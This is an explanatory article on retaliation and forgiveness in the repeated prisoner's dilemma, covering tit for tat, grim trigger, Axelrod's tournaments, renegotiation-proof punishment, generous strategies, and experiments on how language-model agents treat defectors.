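# Retaliation against persistent defectors: how cooperative AI agents should respond in repeated games

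## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the problem of persistent defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better when both cooperate than when both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Game theorists, biologists and computer scientists treat the game as the standard model of conflict between private incentives and the common good. The repeated (or iterated) version also models reciprocity, because the same two players meet many times and each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

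A cooperative player in the repeated game must decide how to respond to an opponent that keeps defecting. If it keeps cooperating, the opponent can exploit it for as long as the game lasts. If it responds to the first defection by defecting forever, it will lose good partners over a single mistake. This is now a practical problem for software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact, and that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

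### A single round

The four payoffs are T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell of the table, the first number is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
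| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Robert Axelrod used these numbers in his 1980 computer tournaments, and researchers still use them. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) applies them to GPT-5.2 and three other language models, whose opponents include a program that always defects. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. For the repeated game, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other (2.5 points a round on average) do worse than two who cooperate (3).

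If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives her more points either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. Bob's position is the same, so two players who each follow their own interest end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 points to 5 by defecting alone.

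### What repetition adds

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) recounts how the first people to play the prisoner's dilemma grew more cooperative over time. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play several rounds of it in the 1950s. John Nash replied that the players had been playing a different game, because the rounds were connected.

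Models of repeated games usually link the rounds with a continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so δ = 0.99 means a hundred rounds on average. The uncertainty about the end matters because if both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can reward or punish the other afterwards, and both should defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

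The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when a repeated game has no known last round, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player that always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. If δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, the defector's average payoff, weighted by the chance of reaching each round, is 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. This is less than 3 whenever δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9, it is 1.4.

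This shows only that cooperation can hold. Defection by both players in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least P can arise in some equilibrium. Equilibrium theory therefore does not identify a single rule for dealing with a defector. The calculation in the last paragraph is also relevant only to an opponent that changes course when defection no longer raises its payoff.

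### A hundred rounds against a defector

A persistent defector is an opponent that keeps defecting whatever the other side does. Over 100 rounds against an agent that always cooperates, it scores 5 points per round and finishes with 500, while the cooperator finishes with 0. Against tit for tat, it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Tit for tat scores 0 in the first round and finishes with 99.

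No strategy can score more than 100 against an opponent that always defects, and an agent reaches 100 only by defecting in every round. Tit for tat loses one point by cooperating in the first round. The defector also does badly, since two cooperators would have scored 300 each. Retaliation does not bring about cooperation here, and it reduces the joint total from 500 points, when the other agent always cooperates, to 203. By joint total alone, always cooperating would be the better response. The case for retaliating rests on how the points are distributed and on how other, more adaptable opponents will respond.

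### Four opponents that look alike

An agent in the middle of a game does not know whether its opponent is a persistent defector. Three defections in a row, for example, could come from at least four kinds of opponent.

One is the fixed defector of the last example. Forgiving it is pure loss.

Another is a reciprocator that keeps defecting because of an earlier error. Hilbe and colleagues point out that tit for tat cannot correct mistakes, because one accidental defection draws a defection in reply, which draws another, and cooperation between two such players breaks down. The mistake may be the agent's own. If it accidentally defects once against an opponent that plays grim trigger (cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever), the opponent's moves from the next round on will be identical to those of a fixed defector. Errors of this kind arise easily in software. In the experiments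 in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the program records a defection for a model whose reply is still unreadable after one retry, and an opponent that sees only the moves cannot tell that bad formatting was the cause.

The opportunist defects when it is safe to do so. It tries a defection and keeps defecting if the other player doesn't retaliate. Programmers have deliberately written such strategies, and *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) lists Prober, Hard Prober and Tester. Patience is the wrong response because it is what the opportunist is testing for, but prompt retaliation may well lead it to cooperate.

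The learner is the hardest to classify because it adjusts its strategy according to past payoffs, and it may be defecting now only because defection has worked so far. Hilbe and colleagues analyse a player who commits to one strategy while the opponent occasionally revises its own in search of a higher payoff. In that setting, the committed player's strategy determines what the opponent learns to do. An agent that always cooperates teaches a learner to defect, while an agent that never cooperates again after a defection gives the learner no reason to try anything else.

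### Writing a strategy down

In full generality a strategy is a rule that takes the whole history of play and returns a probability of cooperating, which is how *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it. Much of the theory confines itself to memory-one strategies, which look only at the last round. Five numbers describe such a strategy completely: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and then the probabilities after each of the four possible outcomes, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first. Three examples:

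- Tit for tat is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0).
- Grim trigger is (1; 1, 0, 0, 0).
- Forgiver is (1; 1, 0, 1, 1).

All three start by cooperating, keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, and defect after the opponent has exploited them (the CD entry). They differ in the last two entries. Tit for tat returns to cooperation after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated, whereas grim trigger keeps defecting. Forgiver cooperates even after mutual defection, so it punishes for only one round before cooperating again.

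A fixed defector always plays D, so only the first number and the entries for CD and DD are used against it. Tit for tat and grim trigger have the same values for all three, so both score 99 points over a hundred rounds. Forgiver has a 1 for DD, so it cooperates and is exploited every second round. Values between 0 and 1 are also allowed, and produce a player that forgives or defects only some of the time.

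A *nice* strategy is never the first to defect. Always cooperating is nice, so a nice strategy may offer no protection against defectors. A *partner* strategy is a nice strategy against which no opponent can earn more than the 3 a round it would get by cooperating fully. Whether a strategy qualifies depends on δ as well as on the payoffs. Tit for tat needs δ above two thirds, not just the one half in the earlier calculation, because an opponent can do better than defect in every round. It can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next, which beats steady cooperation when δ is between one half and two thirds.

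A *rival* strategy never earns less than any opponent it plays. Always defecting is a rival strategy, but tit for tat is not, because it loses narrowly to a constant defector, 99 to 104. Hilbe and colleagues show that no strategy can be both a partner and a rival in a game of finite expected length, since a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. The loss in the opening round vanishes from the average only if the game goes on forever and later rounds count as much as early ones. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) searches that setting for "friendly rivals", which meet both definitions.

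### Where an AI agent's strategy comes from

The oldest way to give an agent a strategy is to program it. The entrants in Axelrod's tournaments were programs. A software library named after him now offers more than 240 such strategies, according to the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity*. Anyone can read the code and see how the agent will treat a defector.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its strategy by playing many games rather than being given one. It typically starts by choosing almost at random, and it receives a numerical reward after each move. A learning rule then makes the choices that led to higher total reward more likely. The resulting strategy depends heavily on the other players the agent met in training. For example, an agent that met only cooperators has never had to respond to a defection.

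In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) presented the game to models as text. They described two options labelled L and R, listed the points for each combination, told the model that its final reward was the total over all rounds, reported what each side had done in the previous round, and asked for a single letter. They put each of the five memory-one situations to a model fifty times to determine its strategy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, always defected after the other agent had exploited it and always cooperated otherwise, which is the Forgiver strategy. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", the same model defected in all 250 answers, although the original prompt had already named total points as the reward.

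An agent may not be pursuing the payoffs in the table. For a language model, the points are words in a prompt. Winning 5 of them does not change the model, and its response reflects earlier training on other material and for other ends. Designers of reinforcement learners often change the reward deliberately. Hammond and colleagues list several such changes that have improved cooperation, including an aversion to unequal outcomes. If an agent's reward is its own points minus half the gap between the two scores, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating. The agent therefore no longer gains by exploiting a cooperator, though it still does best to defect against a defector.

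Payoffs in deployment may also differ from those in the experiment. An agent that buys, schedules or negotiates acts for someone who may care about reputation, the other side's welfare, or something unlike the experiment's points. The definitions of partner and rival use the payoffs the analyst counts, so they predict behaviour only to the extent that agents pursue those payoffs. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and say that current behavioural evaluations give limited guidance on the risks in deployment.

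### Four views and three open questions

Researchers have proposed four broad responses to persistent defectors. The first is strict reciprocity, in which the agent defects after every defection so that no one gains from exploiting it for long. The second is more lenient. The agent leaves some defections unpunished, accepting continued losses to real defectors so that it can restore cooperation with everyone else after a mistake. The third prioritizes security, using strategies that never let the opponent score higher than the agent. The fourth is to stop retaliating and instead leave, sign a binding contract, or appeal to outsiders.

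Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. Can an agent tell early enough to act on it whether a partner is a persistent defector or made a mistake? Does training produce agents that retaliate when exploited but do not exploit others, or does it tend to produce either both habits or neither? How do language models treat defectors when the instructions and setting differ from those of the textbook game?

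## First view: answer every defection in kind

The oldest answer to a persistent defector is strict reciprocity, which means retaliating promptly and without fail. Supporters argue that most opponents can choose whether to cooperate, and that they will if defection is sure to lose them more than it gains. Supporters do not hope to reform a fixed defector, but over a hundred rounds against such an opponent, tit for tat gives up only one point.

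The economist James Friedman gave the threat its classic form, the trigger strategy, in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Players cooperate until someone defects, then play the equilibrium of the single game in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma this strategy is called grim trigger, and Robert Axelrod later named it "Friedman" after the economist.

### How much future deterrence needs

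Suppose an opponent is weighing its first defection against grim trigger. If it goes on cooperating, it can expect R in this round and in every later one, or R/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects, it earns T once and at most P a round after that. Cooperating pays at least as much when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or one half, which corresponds to a game expected to last only two rounds. The chance of another round never changes, so the comparison is the same in round 50 as in round 1.

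Tit for tat needs a longer future because an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating. Each two-round cycle earns the opponent T + δS, compared with R + δR for steady cooperation. Alternating no longer beats cooperating when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here, or an expected length of three rounds. At δ = 0.6, an alternating opponent averages 3.125 points a round, a steady cooperator 3 and a constant defector 2.6. No other plan needs checking because tit for tat's next move depends only on the opponent's last one, so one of these three is always a best reply.

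The same arithmetic shows why the reply should be prompt. If an agent takes n rounds to react, counting the round of the first defection, the opponent collects T in all n rounds before grim punishment starts, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/2. An agent that checks its records only every five rounds therefore needs δ to be at least about 0.87. The certainty of the reply also matters, because if the agent is known to overlook every first defection, each opponent can defect once without being punished.

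These thresholds vary widely with the payoffs. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah tested people on a version of the game with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. Both formulas give 49/51, or about 0.96, for that game, so retaliation deters defection only if the players can expect at least about 25 rounds. If a designer applies the textbook threshold of one half or two thirds to a game with a larger temptation, the agent's threats will be too weak.

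### The folk theorem

Friedman's trigger strategies can support any pair of average payoffs that is better for both players than the equilibrium of the single game, if δ is high enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to every feasible pair in which each player gets more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, P, because a player that always defects gets at least P and an opponent that always defects can hold it to P. Grim punishment is therefore as severe as any punishment can be, and it can enforce any outcome that another threat could.

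The threat of permanent retaliation can deter defection, but it can also keep a player in an arrangement that exploits him. Suppose Alice and Bob follow a plan in which Bob always cooperates and Alice defects every second round. She averages 4 points per round and he averages 1.5. If either departs from the plan, both defect for ever. At δ = 0.9, Bob still does best by following the plan. In a round when Alice is due to defect, he can expect about 14.2 points in total by cooperating and 10 by defecting. In a round when she is due to cooperate, he can expect about 15.8 by cooperating and 14 by defecting.

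Fudenberg and Maskin found a similarly wide range of possible outcomes in long games with a known end, when players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Recommending one rule over the others requires some evidence about the opponents an agent is likely to meet.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for a tournament, and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. The program with the most total points won. In a single match, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per match.

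The top eight programs were all nice. They scored close to 600 with one another, so their order depended on how they handled the rest. Grim trigger was among them and finished seventh. The scores that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint from the tournament show where it fell behind. (Their Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.)

| Opponent | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
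|---|---|---|
| The eight nice programs (average) | 599 | 599 |
| Graaskamp | 597 | 307 |
| Downing | 597 | 207 |
| Four other programs (average) | 286 | 300 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 598 |
| All 15 | 504 | 473 |

Grim trigger did far better than tit for tat against RANDOM, where there was no cooperation to restore. It lost the tournament because of its scores against Graaskamp and Downing, two programs Axelrod called "kingmakers". Both defected first but cooperated almost fully with an opponent that gave them the chance. Without those two matches, grim trigger would have averaged 507 points and tit for tat 490.

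For his second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants a full analysis of the first and hid the length of the matches. He set a 0.00346 chance of a match ending after each move (δ = 0.99654), then drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. The field grew to 63 strategies, and tit for tat won again.

Tit for tat won both tournaments without outscoring a single opponent. It can never outscore one, because it defects only after the other side has defected, so at any point in a match it is either level or 5 points behind. Its total was high because its opponents' totals were high too. Axelrod attributed its success to being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". Niceness avoids needless conflict, retaliation discourages an opponent from continuing to defect, and forgiveness gives the opponent a way back to cooperation. Clarity helps the opponent recognise the pattern and see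 that cooperation is the best reply. In his advice, Axelrod used "provocable" to mean retaliatory, and he also warned players not to envy the other side's score.

Replays of the tournament help show how much of this was luck. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the replays. Otto Borufsen's program, a version of tit for tat with some added ways out of mutual retaliation, won 31 percent. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies to the field, in every possible combination, tit for tat still won at least 60 percent of the time.

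Tit for tat's victory was not luck, but the mix of entries helped it. Players cooperated in 75 percent of all moves. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated with it. A rule that returns cooperation for cooperation will do well against such programs, but tit for tat loses its lead in larger modern tournaments and when errors sometimes change a move.

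### What the victory depended on

Rapoport and colleagues used the match scores from Axelrod's first tournament to work out which programs would have won under a different format. Three groups of five programs each produced a winner, and the three winners met in a final. The researchers worked through all 756,756 ways to form the groups. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 percent of the tournaments. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 percent and one labelled S&R nearly 25 percent. In a tournament confined to the eight nice programs, S&R came first and tit for tat tied for last.

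These results are only weak evidence against strict reciprocity. In the published scores, S&R led tit for tat by 4 points out of about 4,800 among the eight nice programs. That lead probably came from the fixed length of 200 rounds. In their match S&R scored 600 and tit for tat 595, the exact scores they would get if S&R cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two. An opponent that knows when the game ends can always do this, and no retaliator can stop it. Axelrod removed the opportunity in his second tournament. In the two-stage version, the eight nice programs, all of which cooperated with cooperators, still took 99.7 percent of the wins.

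The choice of criterion makes a larger difference. Most sports rank competitors by matches won, and tit for tat comes last by that measure because it won none. The program with the most wins, 12, was eleventh on points. Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two rankings across the 15 programs, and a negative one (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs. Which ranking matters depends on what the agent is for. An agent that buys supplies for a company has no obvious reason to care whether the seller also did well. But losing every encounter narrowly may be a serious fault in an agent whose rivals can use their gains against it.

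Their argument about payoffs is partly conjecture. They propose a game with T = 200 and S = −200, where mutual cooperation still earns 1 point, and doubt that tit for tat would win a tournament with these payoffs. Being exploited once would cancel the points from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation, the length of a match in the first tournament. They did not run the tournament they propose, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

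### Whether the threat is credible

Deterrence works only if the opponent believes that the agent will retaliate. After a defection, the threat has already failed, and the agent must decide whether carrying it out is still worthwhile. Game theorists therefore require subgame perfection, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. After any history of play, including histories that the players' strategies would never produce, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

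Two grim-trigger players pass this test. After a defection each expects the other to defect for ever, so punishing is simply the best reply.

Tit for tat, the more popular rule, fails this test when both players use it. Suppose Bob has defected once, and both will follow tit for tat after Alice responds. If Alice retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other, and her expected total is 5/(1 − δ²). If she lets the defection pass, both cooperate from then on, and her expected total is 3/(1 − δ). Letting it pass is better whenever δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.9, for example, forgiveness is worth 30 points to her and retaliation about 26. So in any game long enough for tit for tat to deter defection comfortably, Alice would rather not retaliate.

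This difficulty arises for an agent that reconsiders its plan each round, or one whose owner can step in and stop retaliation that is lowering its payoff. If Alice is instead a program that nobody can alter during the game, she will retaliate whether or not it raises her payoff, and an opponent who has read her code will expect her to.

### The temptation to call it off

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, formalised a problem with grim trigger, which is that players may agree to call off the punishment. Subgame perfection ensures only that neither player can gain by changing course alone. After a defection, two grim-trigger players each get 1 point per round for the rest of the game when they could get 3. If they can talk, one may well propose to overlook the defection, and the other would gain by accepting. A player who expects this has no punishment to fear,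 so the threat no longer deters defection. Farrell and Maskin consider the usual argument inconsistent, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation have no clear reason to give it up after one of them cheats.

An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise under it is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because it can lead to either permanent cooperation or permanent defection, and cooperation is better for both players. Permanent defection from the start passes trivially because it leads to only one situation.

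Their repair is to reward the punisher. After an offence, the offender must cooperate for a set number of rounds while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the offender refuses, the punishment starts again. Suppose the penance lasts one round and δ = 0.9. An offender who accepts it gets 0 now and 3 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 27. An offender who refuses gets 1 now and faces the same penance next round, for an expected total of about 25. The original offence also leaves the offender worse off, with an expected total of 29.3 instead of the 30 from steady cooperation. The punisher expects 32 if the penance goes ahead and 30 if both players agree to skip it, so it will reject a plea to forget the offence.

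In play, this differs from tit for tat in one move. Each cell of the table gives the offender's move first.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | One round of penance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the offence) | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C |

In round 3 the tit-for-tat offender retaliates against the retaliation and the feud continues, whereas under the repair it accepts the loss, which ends the feud. *The Logic of Contrition*, half of the report *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997), develops the idea with strategies that track each player's "standing". A persistent defector never accepts the loss, so the agent keeps defecting against it and scores 99 points in a hundred rounds, the same as tit for tat.

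One round of penance deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, and shorter games need a longer penance. Farrell first conjectured that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that it could, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accept the correction and add that allowing renegotiation does not raise the δ needed for cooperation. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a faulty step in their main proof, but their conditions still hold once the proof is corrected.

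The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case for retaliation, because one player's loss can be the other's gain. But when punishment hurts both sides, renegotiation limits what threats can achieve. For two firms that compete on price, Farrell and Maskin calculate that full collusion survives only if each firm gets at least nearly a third of the profit.

Other theorists change the negotiation instead of the punishment. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Matthew Rabin assumes that players distrust the promises of someone who has already cheated, so that person's offer to start afresh is less persuasive. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov and Strulovici add a stage at the end of each round in which one player may propose a new plan. The players can then keep a punishment in place by penalising whoever proposes to drop it and rewarding the one who refuses.

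All of these repairs require a lot from the players. For the penance to work, both must know the procedure and agree on who offended. If each thinks the other is at fault, each will defect and wait for the other to give way. Even when both cheat at once, Farrell and Maskin need an arbitrary convention that player 2 takes the punishment. Two copies of the same program can share such a convention, but strangers probably do not.

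### People against a grim robot

The theory also assumes that the opponent understands the threat and responds to it sensibly. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this with people under the most favourable conditions they could create. Each person played 24 repeated games against a computer that used grim trigger. The instructions explained its strategy, participants had to pass a quiz on it before starting, and the screen showed the computer's next move before they chose. Participants therefore did not have to guess what their opponent would do, and they had no human partner to feel sorry for.

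The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, which again put the threshold at one half. Players knew each game's δ, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They should have cooperated in every round when δ was above one half and in none when it was below. Two of 100 students and one of 149 workers recruited online did so throughout. In a later session with longer games, where δ went up to 0.85, three of 101 students did.

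The players did respond to the threat of punishment. In the first group of students, cooperation in the opening round rose from about 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. The rise was gradual, whereas in theory cooperation should jump at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the players in both original groups opened by cooperating, although defecting had a higher expected total. At δ = 0.7, about a quarter opened by defecting, which cut their expected total from 250 points to 190, even though the punishment was certain, permanent and fully explained to them.

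Many players who began by cooperating later defected, apparently because they were guessing which round would be the last, a behavior Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing". It makes no sense when the game is equally likely to end after every round, yet only 22 to 31 percent of players in the three groups never did it, and in the two original groups it became more common with practice. Retaliation cannot deter a player who believes the game is about to end.

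The opposite mistake is the most informative one for choosing between grim trigger and a milder rule. More than half of the players in each group cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game. Some may have pressed the wrong key or wanted to test the computer. Whatever the reason, they got 15 points for cooperating instead of 30, and the computer went on defecting. A tit-for-tat opponent would have cooperated in the next round. With these payoffs, however, tit for tat deters defection only when δ is at least 0.75, and δ was lower than that in every game of the original sessions.

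## Second view: forgive some defections

The second view is that a cooperative agent should leave some defections unpunished, so that one mistake does not ruin a good partnership. Its supporters have to show that the agent can tolerate the points this gives to permanent defectors, and that opponents who notice the leniency will not start to exploit it.

### How one error spreads

In the match below, Alice and Bob both play tit for tat. An asterisk marks a move that came out wrong by accident.

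| Round | Alice | Bob | Points (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | C | D* | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | D* | D | 1, 1 |
| 7 | D | D | 1, 1 |

Bob's slip in round 2 starts a feud of alternating defections, and Alice's slip in round 6 turns it into mutual defection. If Bob had slipped in round 6 instead, both would have cooperated from then on. A second error is therefore as likely to cause mutual defection as to restore cooperation, and once both are defecting, the next error starts the feud again. In a long match, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round instead of 3.

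The general payoff formula in *Direct Reciprocity* gives this same average, 2.25, for any error rate above zero. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already found that tit for tat does much worse even when noise is arbitrarily low. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked the result with simulated matches of 500 rounds, in which tit for tat scored no better against a copy of itself than against a random player.

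Rarer errors delay the damage. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, a tit-for-tat player still has a 57 percent chance of cooperating in round 100, and the average score over the first hundred rounds is 2.62 points. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that errors also reduced cooperation among people when a person's partner followed strict tit for tat.

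### The most an agent can forgive

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability q after a defection, whether or not the defection was an error. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage without exposing the agent to exploitation. How generous the agent can safely be depends on two ways an opponent could exploit it.

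An opponent can defect in every round. After the first round, it meets cooperation with probability q, so it averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P),

which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs.

Or it can alternate. When it defects, it earns T, because it has just cooperated and the agent is cooperating in return. In the next round it cooperates, and earns R if the agent forgives and S if it does not. Two rounds of this are worth no more than two rounds of steady cooperation when

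T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, which rearranges to q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The smaller of the two limits applies, and here it is 1/3, so the agent can forgive less than a third of all defections. Hilbe and colleagues, who give this formula for games that never end, require q to stay strictly below the limit. At exactly 1/3, an alternating opponent still earns 3 a round and has no reason to stop, while the agent's own average drops to 2.17.

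If the game may end after any round, the agent must forgive less often. The alternator gains first and loses a round later, so the second limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). This limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and falls to zero at δ = 2/3, where only strict tit for tat still deters the alternator.

The table gives long-run averages per round for three levels of generosity. The last two columns leave out errors.

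| Chance of forgiving a defection | Two copies, 1% errors | Two copies, 5% errors | Agent against a permanent defector | The defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

Against a permanent defector, the most generous of the three agents earns 0.67 points a round instead of 1. The defector earns 2.33, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so an opponent that responds to its payoffs has a reason to start cooperating. If the opponent never changes, the agent keeps losing a third of a point per round until the match ends.

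An agent can safely forgive at most 1/3 of defections, but it may not need to forgive that many. With 1 percent errors, forgiving one defection in ten recovers almost 90 percent of what tit for tat loses, and the agent loses less than a third as much to a defector as it would by forgiving 1/3. More frequent errors strengthen the case for forgiving closer to the limit.

Generous tit for tat has also done well in simulated evolution, where successful strategies spread and random new ones appear. Hilbe and colleagues describe how simulated populations often moved from always defecting to tit for tat, and then to generous tit for tat. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported this pattern in 1992. Generous tit for tat took over only after tit for tat had driven out the defectors.

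### Remembering more than one round

An agent that remembers several rounds can respond to how often its opponent defects. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out how generous such an agent can be. Their clearest result is for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. An agent that counts its opponent's defections in the last n rounds follows a partner strategy if it always cooperates when the count is zero and its probability of cooperating is below 1 by at least c/(nb) for each defection counted.

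With c = 1, b = 3 and n = 2, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points a round. The agent's probability of cooperating must drop by 1/6 per defection, so it can cooperate with probability 5/6 after one defection in the last two rounds and 2/3 after two. An opponent that defects once keeps the 1 point it would have given up by cooperating. The agent remembers the defection for two rounds, and in each of them it is 1/6 less likely to give the opponent 3 points. The opponent therefore loses half a point on average in each round and comes out even. In general, a defection gains the opponent c once and stays in memory for n rounds, so it must reduce the opponent's expected benefit by c/n in each of them.

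A permanent defector fills the agent's memory with defections, and the agent then cooperates with probability 1 − c/b, however long its memory is. In the example, the agent loses 0.67 points per round and the defector gains 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. A longer memory lets the agent spread its response to an isolated defection over more rounds, but it doesn't reduce the agent's loss against a permanent defector.

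With n = 2, the timing of that response is flexible. If the opponent defected in one of the last two rounds, the agent's probability of cooperating can depend on which round it was. Only the average of the two probabilities has to be 5/6 or less. The agent could therefore ignore a defection in the last round if it cooperated with a probability of at most 2/3 one round later. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, doesn't meet this condition because it never responds to a single defection. With the textbook payoffs, an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 4 points per round against it, while tit for two tats averages 1.5. It can still do well against opponents that don't look for this weakness. Hilbe and colleagues note that it would have won Axelrod's first tournament if someone had entered it.

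Glynatsi and colleagues show that if an agent looks only at its opponent's last n moves, a finite number of checks can prove that its strategy deters every opponent, including those with far longer memories. The opponent always has a deterministic best reply that depends only on its own last n moves, and such a reply produces a short repeating sequence. In the donation game with n = 2, it is enough to check two sequences, constant defection and strict alternation. With n = 3, there are five to check. Other payoffs, including the textbook ones, add further conditions.

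Simulated evolution favoured somewhat stricter rules than the theory requires. In populations of 100, the most successful strategies with two rounds of memory were more likely to punish a defection in the last round than one in the round before, although the two are interchangeable in equilibrium. Glynatsi and colleagues attribute this to imperfect cooperators. Random mutation produces strategies that cooperate, for example, 99 percent of the time after full cooperation, and among these, the ones that punish immediately are harder to displace. This supports the strict reciprocator's case for prompt retaliation, even within a forgiving strategy.

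The rule also assumes that moves never go wrong, even though errors are the reason for forgiving some defections. If errors are extremely rare, almost all of these strategies remain very close to equilibrium. For more frequent errors, Glynatsi and colleagues found a smaller set that still works, including generous tit for tat and variants that delay punishment. Whether other strategies also work is an open question.

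### Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver

Two other lenient strategies use the agent's own last move as well as the opponent's. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches otherwise. Forgiver, which Claude Sonnet 4 played in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, defects once after the opponent has exploited it and then cooperates again.

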